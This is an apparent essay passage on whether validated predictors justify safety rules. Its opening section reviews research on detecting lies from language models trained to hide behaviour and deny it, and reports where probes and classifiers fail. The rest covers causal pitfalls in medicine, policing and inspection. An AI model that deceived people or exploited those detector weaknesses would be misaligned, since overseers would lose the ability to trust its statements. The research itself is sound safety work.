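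3. The model does not treat the situation as fiction. In a scenario in which a secret service agent hides a security breach from the president, Gemini described its own posture and facial expression like a novelist. Asked who would write prompts like those in this benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

4. The behaviour is more than a reflex. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be similar. To tell the difference, researchers have to change what the other person seems to believe and check whether the model adapts.

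A useful benchmark needs honest examples with the same instructions and wording as the deceptive ones, or a detector can score well without detecting deception. It also needs a correct answer key, because an answer that contradicts a wrong key may be honest. When Cooney and colleagues had an AI model check the answers in one Liars' Bench set, the model's judgments differed from the answer key for 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

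### A test with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to meet the first condition. They trained 13 models to behave in a hidden way and deny it, and kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed it knew the truth. One model believed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. It used feminine forms when it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, which is good evidence that the belief affected its behaviour outside the denials.

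They compared detectors on these models and on the original models from which they had made them, which lied only because a prompt told them to. For both measures in the table, balanced (class-averaged) accuracy and AUROC, guessing gives 0.5:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
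| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUROCs fell less than the balanced accuracy. Goldowsky-Dill's probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer 75% of the time, but a cut-off chosen on ordinary conversations no longer separated lies from honest answers. Part of the problem is therefore the choice of cut-off, which a developer cannot make properly without labelled examples from the new setting.

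A further check suggests the detectors failed for different reasons. When a model was prompted, but not trained, to hide the user's gender, Goldowsky-Dill's probe scored 0.50, so it could not detect this type of lie at all. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the same test, so the training probably caused its later drop.

A fourth detector, a language model that read the other models' written reasoning, did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favoured it because the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed. This kind of bias is hard to avoid, because researchers can verify that a model believes the opposite of what it says only if they already have some way to detect the lie. Deception that leaves no trace in the reasoning may be the most important kind to catch, but researchers cannot use labels based on reasoning to test whether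 a detector catches it.

### One signal among several

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors can help auditors alongside other tools, even if the detectors respond to misbehaviour in general. The strong hope is that they can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has this goal" with at least 95% confidence. The researchers consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope far from achievable. In a comparison of 31 models, all four of their detectors did better on the more capable ones, which gives some reason for optimism, but the comparison covered only prompted lies.

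Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, using cut-offs that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. The best result for any model was catching 47% of the lies. Suppose a detector performs this well on 100,000 answers, 100 of which are lies. It flags 47 lies, misses 53, and also flags 999 honest answers. An auditor who reads the flagged answers finds a lie in about one of every 22, instead of one in every 1,000, so the detector is well worth using for this purpose.

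Suppose a developer wants to release a model and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is lying when it denies having a hidden goal. If the detector does not flag the denial, the chance falls only to about 12%. Repeating the question may not help much, because a detector that misses this type of lie will probably miss it every time. The 12% figure is right only if the detector catches unstaged lies as often as staged ones, and nobody has the examples to check that.

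The opposing argument is that probes trained on simple cases sometimes generalise surprisingly well, so a probe might already detect strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that this is possible, but object that nobody can currently test it, and that developers need evidence that a detector works before they take costly steps because of it, such as pausing a model's deployment. Until that evidence exists, alarms are best used to decide which conversations to investigate, and a lack of alarms is weak evidence that a model is safe to release.

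## From a correct prediction to a safety rule that works

A rule based on a predictor can kill people even when the predictor has accurate labels, uses only inputs available in time, and does well at hospitals that played no part in building it. The predictor estimates what will happen if everyone keeps acting as they did in the records, but the rule changes how they act.

### Asthma and pneumonia

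In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one of them: pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death than those without. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that a smaller share of them died.

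Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 15% would die without it. A model trained on the records correctly predicts a 5% risk for them. A hospital then adopts the rule "treat at home anyone whose risk is below 8%". Asthma patients are now sent home without intensive care, and deaths per 1,000 of them rise from 50 to 150.

If Y₁ stands for what happens to a patient in intensive care and Y₀ for what happens to the same patient at home, the model estimates the first of these probabilities and the rule needs the second:

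P(Y₁ = death | asthma) = 0.05

P(Y₀ = death | asthma) = 0.15

External validation at another hospital that also sends asthma patients to intensive care would confirm the 5% and miss the problem. A larger dataset would not help either, because hardly any asthma patients in it stayed at home. The link between asthma and survival is spurious only for deciding who can stay at home, and a manager could rely on it when using the same model to forecast next month's deaths with care unchanged.

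Intensive care may not explain the whole pattern. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, the doctors also thought that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. That advantage could remain after the rule changed, and the records alone don't show how large it is.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a visible weight. The team decided not to use the networks on patients. It could have corrected them for asthma, but it worried about similar patterns nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma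 pattern, because people could change the weight it gave to asthma.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a model whose terms an expert can plot and edit one at a time. On data from 14,199 patients, its AUROC of 0.857 was the highest of the five methods they compared. It too associated asthma with lower risk. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care is again the reason.

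An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. If deleting it gave asthma patients roughly the average risk of death in the data, about 11%, the 8% rule would keep them in hospital, although the estimate would still be below 15%. Either repair would probably lower the model's score on a benchmark made from the old records, because asthma patients in those records died less often.

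### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions need only a forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with a policymaker who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The first has to know how likely rain is. The second has to know whether dancing causes it. They express the difference in a formula for how the payoff π changes with a decision X₀ when the outcome is Y:

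dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the action's value for a given outcome, so estimating it requires a forecast of Y. The second term depends on how much the action changes the outcome. It is zero for the umbrella, which does not affect the rain. The first term is zero for the rain dance, which is worth nothing unless it brings rain.

Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements for older Americans. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon after surgery suffers the pain and gets little of the benefit. They predicted deaths between one and twelve months after surgery, and left out the first month because the operation itself may cause those deaths. Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period, but among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% did. Giving that group's operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk would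 avoid 10,512 futile operations a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would not have died, almost four for every futile operation avoided.

Even this forecast supports a decision only if the riskiest patients do not benefit unusually from surgery. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether those patients had seen doctors more often for joint pain, or had received more physical therapy or injections, and found no significant difference. The check is sensible but indirect, because it measures how much treatment patients sought, not how much surgery would help them.

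Sending a pneumonia patient home changes the patient's chance of dying, so the decision needs more than a forecast of whether the patient is likely to die. It can be mistaken for a decision like whether to carry an umbrella, which needs only a forecast because carrying one doesn't affect the rain.

Among safety rules, those that choose sites for inspection are closest to the decision to carry an umbrella, which depends on a forecast of rain. Kleinberg and colleagues count health inspections among their prediction problems, citing the Yelp study, whose predictions were much less accurate when Altenburger and Ho tested them on all of Seattle's inspections. An inspection does not create the hazard it is meant to find, so an inspectorate mostly needs a good forecast of where hazards are. But it also needs to know where visits lead to repairs. Suppose 50% of the factories in one group have a serious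 hazard, but their owners can afford to fix only 10% of the hazards inspectors find. In another group, 30% have a hazard and owners fix 60% of those found. A hundred visits remove 5 hazards in the first group and 18 in the second, although hazards are more common in the first.

A rule that stops a process depends more on cause and effect, because it requires comparing what happens if the process stops with what happens if it continues. Old records may contain little evidence about what happens if it continues. If operators have always shut down an overheating machine at once, overheating will rarely precede an accident in the records. A predictor can then learn that overheating is safe, as the pneumonia model did with asthma.

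Operating limits are closest to the rain dance because they set a quantity in order to change the outcome. For example, the owners of ageing plants might run them at low pressure because they distrust the pipes, and those pipes might still leak more often than those in other plants. A predictor would correctly associate low pressure with leaks, but a rule that raised the pressure to prevent leaks would cause more of them. Engineers avoid this mistake when they derive a coolant limit from an analysis of how pressure affects the plant.

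### Predictions that make themselves true

If the hospital with the 8% rule kept checking its model, it would notice that asthma patients were dying three times as often as predicted. Other harmful rules make the predictor look better. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. Because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, the rule withholds treatment from the patients it would help more, and their shorter survival then seems to confirm the model's predictions.

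These invented figures show what can happen with 1,000 patients in each group, if radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours and doubles six-month survival for fast ones:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival with fast tumours | 40% | 20% |
| AUROC for survival | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The rule causes 200 patients to die within six months, and the AUROC rises because the model had already predicted that these patients would die.

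van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version for a model with one yes-or-no input, at a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. If the treatment never lowers any group's chance of survival, and the rule reserves it for patients with good prospects, the AUROC cannot fall. Whether patients are better off depends on what the hospital did before. If it treated everyone, the rule takes a useful treatment away from some of them. If it treated no one, the rule gives some patients a treatment they lacked, and the AUROC rises in that case too. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful rules raised the AUROC by more than 0.1.

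A good rule can also lower its predictor's measured performance. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another would have a heart attack without treatment, and doctors give the first group a drug that lowers its risk to 10%. With 1,000 people in each group, the drug prevents 200 heart attacks, but the predictor's AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.50 because both groups now have the same risk. A hospital that withdrew models whenever their AUROC dropped would therefore withdraw a useful model.

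Checking whether a model's probabilities stay accurate helps only partly. In the radiotherapy example, the model's predicted 40% survival for fast tumours becomes wrong once only 20% of those patients survive, so a hospital that checks would notice a change. In the heart attack example, the predicted 30% also becomes wrong, but because the drug worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities are right both before and after a rule takes effect, the rule either left treatment as it was or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Inaccurate probabilities can therefore be a sign that a rule is having an effect, but someone has to count the deaths to find out whether the effect is good.

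The theorems assume a single input and an earlier policy that treated every patient the same way, a much simpler situation than most hospitals face. The radiotherapy example is still broadly realistic, because doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients with a poor outlook, assuming that treatment would be futile.

### Patrols that create their own records

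A police force can change the labels as well as the outcomes, because officers record the crimes they see on patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of districts A and B, in proportion to the districts' recorded crimes. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the district it represents. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

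Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn,

P(next new ball is for B) = 11n_B / (10n_A + 11n_B)

If the urn holds equal numbers of balls for the two districts, the probability is 52%, about the share of patrols B should get. But if two thirds of the balls are already for B, the probability is 69%. B's share tends to grow whatever its current size, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets every patrol. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the final split depends only on the starting records and luck, so the police never discover that the rates are equal.

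If there are 100 balls of each colour at the start, and we ignore luck, the police would have to record trillions of crimes before B's share reached 90%. The drift is much faster when the crime rates differ more or the model forgets old crimes. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland using estimates of drug use, with each ball having a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The district with more drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within the 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all of them.

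Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because those reports don't depend on where the police patrol. If reports and patrol finds count equally, the researchers' formula puts the busier Oakland district at about 60%, close to the right answer. That calculation assumes residents in both districts report crimes at the true rate, but in Bogotá the share of victims who told the police varied widely between districts.

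Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. If police spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, the police should discard 90% of the crimes that patrols find in A and 10% of those they find in B before retraining the model. The remaining crimes are in proportion to the true rates if patrols find crime equally well in both places. The correction doesn't adjust for unequal reporting.

Ordinary policing has the same problem. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore and found feedback loops both with predictive software and with traditional maps of past crime, so a city that rejects the software may still have a feedback loop. The software was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster.

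### Reports that bring punishment

Sanctions can also distort the records in the opposite direction. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a dropped load that lands beside a worker. Near misses are far more common than accidents, which makes them a tempting input for a predictor, but they usually enter the records only if somebody chooses to report them.

A hypothetical plant had 100 near misses last year, and staff reported 60 of them. The regulator finds that near-miss reports predict serious accidents, and introduces a rule that suspends work at any site with more than 50 reports a year. This year the plant has 120 near misses and staff report 30. The predictor now estimates less danger, even though near misses have risen by a fifth. The original finding could still have been sound, because nobody had a reason to hide near misses when the regulator collected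 the data.

How strongly staff react in a real plant probably depends on who bears the sanction and whether anyone else would notice the event. The regulator cannot tell from the reports alone whether the plant became safer or its staff reported less, so it needs a second count, for instance from sensors or random inspections. It could also leave the reports out of the rule, so that people can report a near miss without triggering a sanction.

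### Putting patrols on trial

The most direct way to find out whether a rule works is to apply it in randomly chosen places and compare the harm there with the harm in the rest. Police forces have done this with predicted hot spots.

In Pittsburgh, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) tested extra patrols over 12 months in a crossover experiment, in which areas take turns at receiving the patrols and serving as the comparison. The models predicted both chronic hot spots, where violence is always common, and temporary ones, where it flares up. These were the numbers of serious violent crimes:

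| Hot spots | Without extra patrols | With extra patrols | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic | 80 | 61 | 24% |
| Temporary | 15 | 10 | 33% |
| All | 95 | 71 | 25% |

The temporary hot spots had the larger percentage reduction, but that was five crimes, which chance could easily produce. The effect there was only weakly significant unless the analysis accounted for how much patrolling each place received. Prediction adds the most at temporary hot spots, because police can easily identify chronic ones without a sophisticated model, so the evidence is weakest where prediction is most useful. The result also depended on what officers did when they arrived, because only foot patrols reduced crime.

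The Pittsburgh trial compared extra patrols with none. A 2012 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested whether patrols guided by predictions worked better than patrols guided by an ordinary crime map. Three districts sent officers on overtime to blocks where a model gave at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the next month. Three similar districts sent overtime patrols where crimes had recently clustered. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts that used the model.

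The predictions may still have been useful, because a trial with only six districts could have missed a worthwhile effect. The commanders also never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on what officers should do, and the hours worked fell by more than 60% over the trial.

The three districts with predictions all used the same kind of model. Two of them shared a commander, and their officers drove in pairs, ignored routine calls and asked residents about local thefts. In the first four months, property crime in those two districts fell by 35% compared with the control districts. Officers in the third district put in fewer hours, went out alone and concentrated on drugs and truancy, and property crime there did not change significantly. RAND cautions that results from a single command cannot establish why crime fell.

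The predicted hot spots also changed little from month to month, so the model may have sent officers to much the same blocks as an ordinary map would. The National Institute of Justice, which paid for the trial, says future trials should check this and consider whether criminals' reactions to the patrols make the forecasts less accurate.

Philadelphia tested several patrol strategies using the same crime forecasting system. CrimeSolutions, a US government database of crime programme ratings, lists the experiment as ineffective overall. Property crime fell significantly with one of the strategies, while violent crime rose significantly with two. Some of that rise could be because police recorded more of the crime that occurred, since more officers on a street may hear of more assaults. The feedback loop can therefore still affect the results of a trial that measures success by police records.

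### Putting alerts on trial

Hospitals can measure deaths more reliably than police can measure crime. A system called CONCERN uses patterns in nurses' records to predict which patients are about to deteriorate. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes how these patterns can reveal a decline before it affects a patient's vital signs. A trial of CONCERN assigned whole hospital units to the system or to usual care, because doctors who saw alerts for some of their patients might start treating the others differently.

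The trial included 74 units and about 60,000 admissions. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients in the units with the system also went home more than half a day sooner on average.

CONCERN relies on clinicians' suspicions, the same kind of information that made the first Epic sepsis model look better than it was. Nurses often record more observations when a patient worries them. The trial directly measured whether passing that worry on to the rest of the team helped patients, which a benchmark could not have shown because the answer depends on what the team does with the information.

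Two other trials support this. A trial of electronic sepsis screening on hospital wards found fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days, and HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that patients with an alert were more likely to get a lactate test and intravenous fluids. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* describes a randomized trial in which a model read heart tracings and alerted doctors to patients at high risk. Among these high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart problems with the alerts and 2.4% without them, and the plausible range for the reduction is 44% to 99%. The flagged patients received more intensive care, but the researchers do not yet fully know how the alerts saved lives.

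These trials tested a score together with the staff who received it and the treatments available. A hospital with too few nurses to answer the alerts might get the same scores and none of the benefit. The trials also cannot show whether a simpler score would have done as well. Finding that out requires a comparison like the one in Shreveport.

Rare accidents are much harder to study this way. Suppose one factory in 1,000 has a fatal explosion each year and a rule would halve that rate. A trial would need about 47,000 factories in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. A national inspectorate might reach that number by combining several years of visits, but no regulator could do so for the pressure limit of a nuclear plant.

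## Whether validation is enough without an explanation

Regulators often have to decide on a safety rule before anyone has tried it, and for rare disasters no trial may ever be large enough. They may have only a predictor that did well in validation and that nobody can explain. The argument for basing a rule on it goes like this:

1. A safety rule may rest on evidence that a method is reliable.
2. Validation shows that this predictor is reliable where the rule will apply.
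3. Explaining how the predictor works would add nothing that the rule needs.

The rule is therefore justified, assuming that the action it triggers does some good.

"How the predictor works" can refer to the model mechanism (how the predictor uses its inputs) or the hazard mechanism (what causes the harm), and people can know one without the other. An inspector can understand how a three-item checklist works without knowing why those items precede accidents, and an engineer can understand how corrosion bursts a pipe without knowing how a neural network predicts which pipes will burst.

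### Reliability as a ground for trust

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium to steady moods without being sure why it works. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used such drugs to defend medical models that nobody can explain. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026), a reply to London and others, summarizes the argument that accuracy should come before explanation where doctors know little about the underlying causes, because less accurate systems harm patients.

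Suppose an opaque model finds 90% of cancers and a readable one finds 85%. Among 10,000 patients with cancer, choosing the readable model means missing 500 more. Missed cases like these are why favouring interpretable models has been called a "lethal prejudice", a charge that *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) disputes. The calculation assumes that the opaque model will still find 90% in use. Suppose a hidden shortcut would cut that to 70%, while the readable model stayed at 85%. The opaque model would then find more cancers on average only if the chance of such a shortcut was below 25%.

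*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends trust in opaque models with a theory called computational reliabilism. The theory extends the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing how the retina works. Similarly, hospital staff may trust the chemotherapy doses a program calculates if the program is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculations. Evidence of reliability includes checks against known solutions and real data, tests of whether the results depend on quirks of the model, a history of successful use, and the judgment of experts.

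Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations don't remove the need for trust. If a second program explains the first, users need a reason to believe the second, which may be just as hard to follow. This is a good objection to explanations that come from a separate model, but it doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read directly, or to a paired edit, which needs no second program.

Even so, Durán and Jongsma do not think reliability alone justifies acting. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both groups could say they were putting safety first. Setting a rule that ties antibiotics to a score means making this choice in advance for every baby, so someone has to justify the choice as well as the score's reliability.

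In this theory, a high benchmark score also does not make a model reliable. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish convicted or wanted people from people with no convictions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) still considers the network unreliable because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that have nothing to do with the shape of a face.

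Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data, noticed a likely shortcut. In the published examples, the people without convictions seem to be smiling slightly and the others frowning. A test with random labels could not have exposed this cue, as in Verma's test of the news model.

Durán's version of reliabilism therefore supports allowing a rule to rest on reliability, though it also suggests that explanations add something. Experts can judge a face classifier unreliable only because they know something about the causes of crime, which are the hazard mechanism in this case. The same standard could count against a predictor that has found a real warning sign that no theory yet explains. Durán replies that no single indicator is decisive, but he does not say how much weight each should have.

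### What a drug trial tests

The comparison with drugs is still in use. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out that although nobody fully understands how paracetamol works, people have trusted it for decades because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. They argue that people can likewise trust a model they do not understand if it is reliable and someone can justify how it distributes benefits and harms.

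In a drug trial, researchers decide at random who gets the drug. This breaks the link between the treatment and everything else about the patients, so apart from chance, any difference in pain must come from the drug. It doesn't matter how the drug works, because any way of relieving pain counts as success. If "do" marks something the researchers assign, the trial estimates

P(relief | do(drug)) − P(relief | do(placebo))

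A predictor can score well on a benchmark by using a hospital's watermark on the image instead of the lungs, because the benchmark preserves the correlation between the watermark and the disease. It therefore matters a great deal which of the two the predictor uses.

The proper equivalent of a drug trial is a trial of the rule, like the trials of hospital alerts. London also wanted hospitals to test opaque systems in prospective trials, so his comparison gives much stronger support to an unexplained model that has passed a trial than to one that has passed only a benchmark. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, similarly says that better outcomes in real use will be the most convincing basis for trust.

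Paracetamol is also the same molecule in every hospital, while a predictor's inputs depend on scanners, billing rules and staff habits. Paracetamol relieves pain through a process in the body, so not understanding that process corresponds to not understanding the hazard mechanism. The example therefore gives little reason to think that not understanding the model mechanism is harmless.

Babic and colleagues give another example to show that understanding doesn't guarantee trust. A transparent and otherwise fair program for allocating donor organs lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this program would trust it less. But that is a reason to want explanations, because patients who can see the penalty can object to it. In an opaque program, it might go unnoticed until someone happened to compare outcomes by type of car.

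### Two predictors with the same results

Even if a safety rule may be based on a predictor's reliability, validation has to show that the predictor will be reliable once the rule is in effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 factories have a serious hazard, and inspectors visit all 1,000, so the labels are accurate. One predictor uses the condition of the machinery, and the other uses the number of minor incidents that staff report. Each flags 80 of the hazardous factories and 90 of the safe ones, so both have an F1 score of 0.59.

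The inspectorate then adopts the rule "inspect every flagged factory", with fines for any hazards found. Among the factories whose reports would have triggered a visit, half stop reporting minor incidents. The hazards themselves stay the same:

| Predictor | Factories flagged | Hazardous factories flagged | Flagged factories with a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery, before and after the rule | 170 | 80 of 100 | 47% |
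| Reports, before the rule | 170 | 80 of 100 | 47% |
| Reports, after the rule | 85 | 40 of 100 | 47% |

The predictor that relies on reports now misses 60 hazardous factories instead of 20. If the inspectorate visits only flagged factories, it will find hazards in 47% of them, as before, and may conclude that the predictor still works and that factories are getting safer. External validation in another region would not have revealed the problem if employers there had no reason to hide incidents either.

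The example is consistent with the principle of relying on reliable methods, because the second predictor was never reliable where the rule would apply. But both predictors had the same validation results, so no one could tell from those results which one would remain reliable.

The inspectorate could foresee this without a full explanation of the model, as long as it knew that the score depended heavily on reports and realised that employers could change how much they reported. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as giving people "defeasible reasons" to act on a model's outputs, meaning reasons that further evidence can defeat. Learning that a score depends on something employers control is an example of such evidence.

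### How much a clean record proves

Developers may offer a long record without failures as evidence of reliability. Suppose each use of a predictor has the same chance p of a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that fits a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

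After 300 uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 uses without a failure, or about 47,000 if one of them fails.

It is hard to collect enough cases to validate a predictor of rare accidents. If one factory in 1,000 explodes each year, a predictor that calls every factory safe is right 99.9% of the time, so a predictor's record on safe factories is almost no evidence that it can detect danger. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of explosions, it would have to predict about 300 in a row, which would take around 300,000 factory-years to observe.

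The cases must also be independent. Suppose 30,000 successful predictions come from only 100 factories, and the predictor either works at a factory or doesn't. The record then amounts to 100 cases, and the predictor could still fail at up to 3% of factories.

Finally, the cases must come from the conditions in which people will use the predictor. Suppose it fails on every reading from a new type of sensor, which supplies one reading in 100,000. A record of 30,000 readings would probably include none from the new sensor. If the plants then switched half their sensors to the new type, the predictor would fail on half the readings. The 3/n rule would still apply to the old mix of sensors, but not to the new mix.

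Knowledge of the hazard mechanism can reduce the need for such a long record. Engineers can set a limit on coolant pressure without waiting for reactors to fail, because they can analyse how pressure affects the plant and test its parts until they break. Their analysis may leave something out, so it needs testing too. But for rare disasters it provides evidence that a record of past predictions cannot realistically supply, which is a good reason to reject the claim that explanations add nothing.

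### What an explanation could add

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) objects both to unexplained models and to explanations that developers add afterwards. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation is right 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Rudin recommends building models that people can understand from the start.

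One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It has more than 130 inputs. On data from a county in Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. Readable models also reduce data-entry errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of at least one error.

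Readability also helps developers improve their data. When Rudin and colleagues worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and find false assumptions about how it was collected, which improved the predictions much more.

These are good reasons to prefer a readable model when it is about as accurate. But reading a model reveals only its mechanism. The three-rule model's rules show that it counts previous offences, but not whether arrests are a fair measure of offending. If the police arrest offenders more often in some neighbourhoods, the model will reproduce that label bias even though its rules are readable. Babic and colleagues also note that for images and text, an equally accurate readable model can be hard to find and may not exist.

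Krishnan doubts that explanation is the right goal. *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) reports that Krishnan identifies three problems people hope explanations will solve: justifying the use of a model's output, detecting discrimination, and settling disagreements between a doctor and a model. Other methods can address at least some of these. For example, developers can look for discrimination by comparing a model's results across groups, without knowing how the model works.

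Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can describe a medical model's behaviour in general but are too unreliable for decisions about individual patients. They recommended thorough validation instead. In tests, people have failed to notice shortcuts on heat maps, which supports the group's doubts about explanations. But validation will not reveal a shortcut that is also present in the validation data, so unreliable explanations are a reason to look for better tests than an ordinary benchmark.

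Disagreements between a model and a doctor are harder to settle by reliability alone. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%. If their errors are independent and there are only two possible answers, the model is right in 69% of the cases where they disagree. That favors deferring to the model on average, but the model may do much worse on scans with an unusual mark. A doctor who notices such a mark can use this observation only if someone knows that the model responds to such marks. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) also concludes that reliabilism does not yet resolve disagreements of this kind.

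### The link between a model and the world

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can learn about the world from a model without understanding its inner workings. The usual obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent. The paper compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque.

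One model identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a good sign of melanoma, so the link between the two has strong support. Another model, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of tests gave little information about who would develop it. Deep Patient may therefore rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests instead of on signs of the diseases themselves.

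The third network guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. With five photographs of each person, it had an AUROC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. The researchers thought this might support a theory that prenatal hormones affect both sexual orientation and the face. But the network also used grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which prenatal hormones don't explain. Knowing more about the network's weights would not provide the missing evidence for the theory.

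This supports part of the claim that explanations add nothing, because a safety rule may not require anyone to follow a network's calculations. But it suggests that high accuracy needs to be backed by evidence about the hazard. Sullivan also accepts that developers need some general knowledge of what a model responds to, so that they can reject one that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. The paper relies on heat maps for this, which may not be enough when nobody suspects the cue.

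Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that machine learning models are linked to the world because they are based on data about it, but that people don't know what causes the patterns the models find. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty". In this view the models are phenomenological, meaning that they describe regularities without explaining them. Sailors similarly used tide tables before anyone understood why the moon causes tides.

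A phenomenological model may be enough for a rule that mostly needs a forecast, such as one that chooses sites for inspection, but not for a rule that changes how a plant operates. But even a model used only for forecasts can be weakly linked to the hazard if its labels are a biased proxy, so Sullivan's concern still applies.

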